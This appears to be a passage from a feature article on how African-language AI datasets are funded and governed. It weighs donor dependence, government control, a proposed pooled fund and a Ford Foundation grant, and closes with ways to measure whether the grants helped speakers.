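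African-run institutions have several advantages. The Hub's staff know which groups already work on a language, and Chair says that when governments ask how to build up language data, they often learn from the Hub that people in their own country are already doing it. Such institutions can fund work on languages that no company wants. They also keep skills on the continent, because the people who run one project can apply what they learned to the next. Because they have to keep working with the same communities, they have good reason to accept a refusal. Chair describes places where young people wanted to digitise their language and elders refused, and she thinks a project should then record the refusal and stop.

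But the Hub's four named funders are all based in Europe or North America, so African language projects can lose support through foreign political decisions they have no control over. As Devex noted, the US Agency for International Development had belonged to the donors' group before the US government abruptly dismantled the agency.

The funders' influence over day-to-day choices is harder to establish. Computing credits clearly tie a team to particular companies, at least for a while, even though the Hub itself argues for independent African infrastructure. Many funders insist on open licences. The Hub does too in its own call, perhaps because it is following its funders or because it agrees with them.

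Shifting control from donors to governments would not necessarily give it to speakers. Chair warns that choosing some languages over others can inflame existing political tensions, and Senegal's project has already left out three of six national languages. A Joola speaker might reasonably trust a foundation in Kilifi more than a ministry in Dakar, or the reverse. However, she can vote in Senegal's elections, while she has no vote over a donor in Seattle.

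Uyi Stewart of the non-profit Data.org told Devex that Africa instead needs something like Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, with donors, companies and local organisations pooling their money and working through one body. He also wants more spending on training, because without African engineers the datasets may mainly serve large technology companies. A pooled fund could prevent teams from duplicating recordings in languages such as Chichewa, and it would make projects less dependent on any single donor. But if its board overlooked a language, teams working on that language would have no other funder to apply to.

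The Ford Foundation has instead given a $1 million grant, described in Ford Foundation's *Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* (2025), to support the Huniki Federation, a cooperative venture of African language start-ups that offer services in several languages. The grant runs until July 2028 and is core support, so the recipients can spend it on salaries and sales as well as on data. The start-ups won't need another donor if they find enough customers by then, while failing to do so would show them and other funders that the market is still too small.

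### Has any of this helped speakers?

The organisers of these programmes mostly publish counts of projects, languages and hours. By early December 2026, less than four months had passed since the announcement of LINGUA Africa's winners, so they could hardly have results for patients or farmers yet. Senegal's partners have built their models and now want people to try them in clinics, schools and offices. Daouda Tandiang Djiba, who heads AI Hub Sénégal, says the task is to turn prototypes into something that makes a concrete difference.

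Older programmes should be able to report more about how their datasets were used, since a dataset from 2021 has had time to end up in a product or be forgotten. Chair reports that the Hub has been working with the Lacuna Fund to locate the Fund's datasets and keep them accessible. A funder that has to search for the data it paid for will have trouble saying who used them.

A fairly simple test could show whether a grant for a service helped. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company, won a LINGUA Africa grant for a Kinyarwanda tutor for community health workers. It could give the tutor to a randomly chosen half of a group of workers, then after six months ask the whole group what they would do for a child with a fever or a woman bleeding after birth. If the workers with the tutor gave better answers, the grant helped. The other workers could then get the tutor too.

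Funders need to wait longer before evaluating datasets. Two years after release, they could ask which services use the recordings, how many people use those services, and how many errors the services make with new speakers. LINGUA Africa's rules already require applicants in the services category to show a credible path to measurable impact. The partners would only have to pay someone outside the project to measure it.
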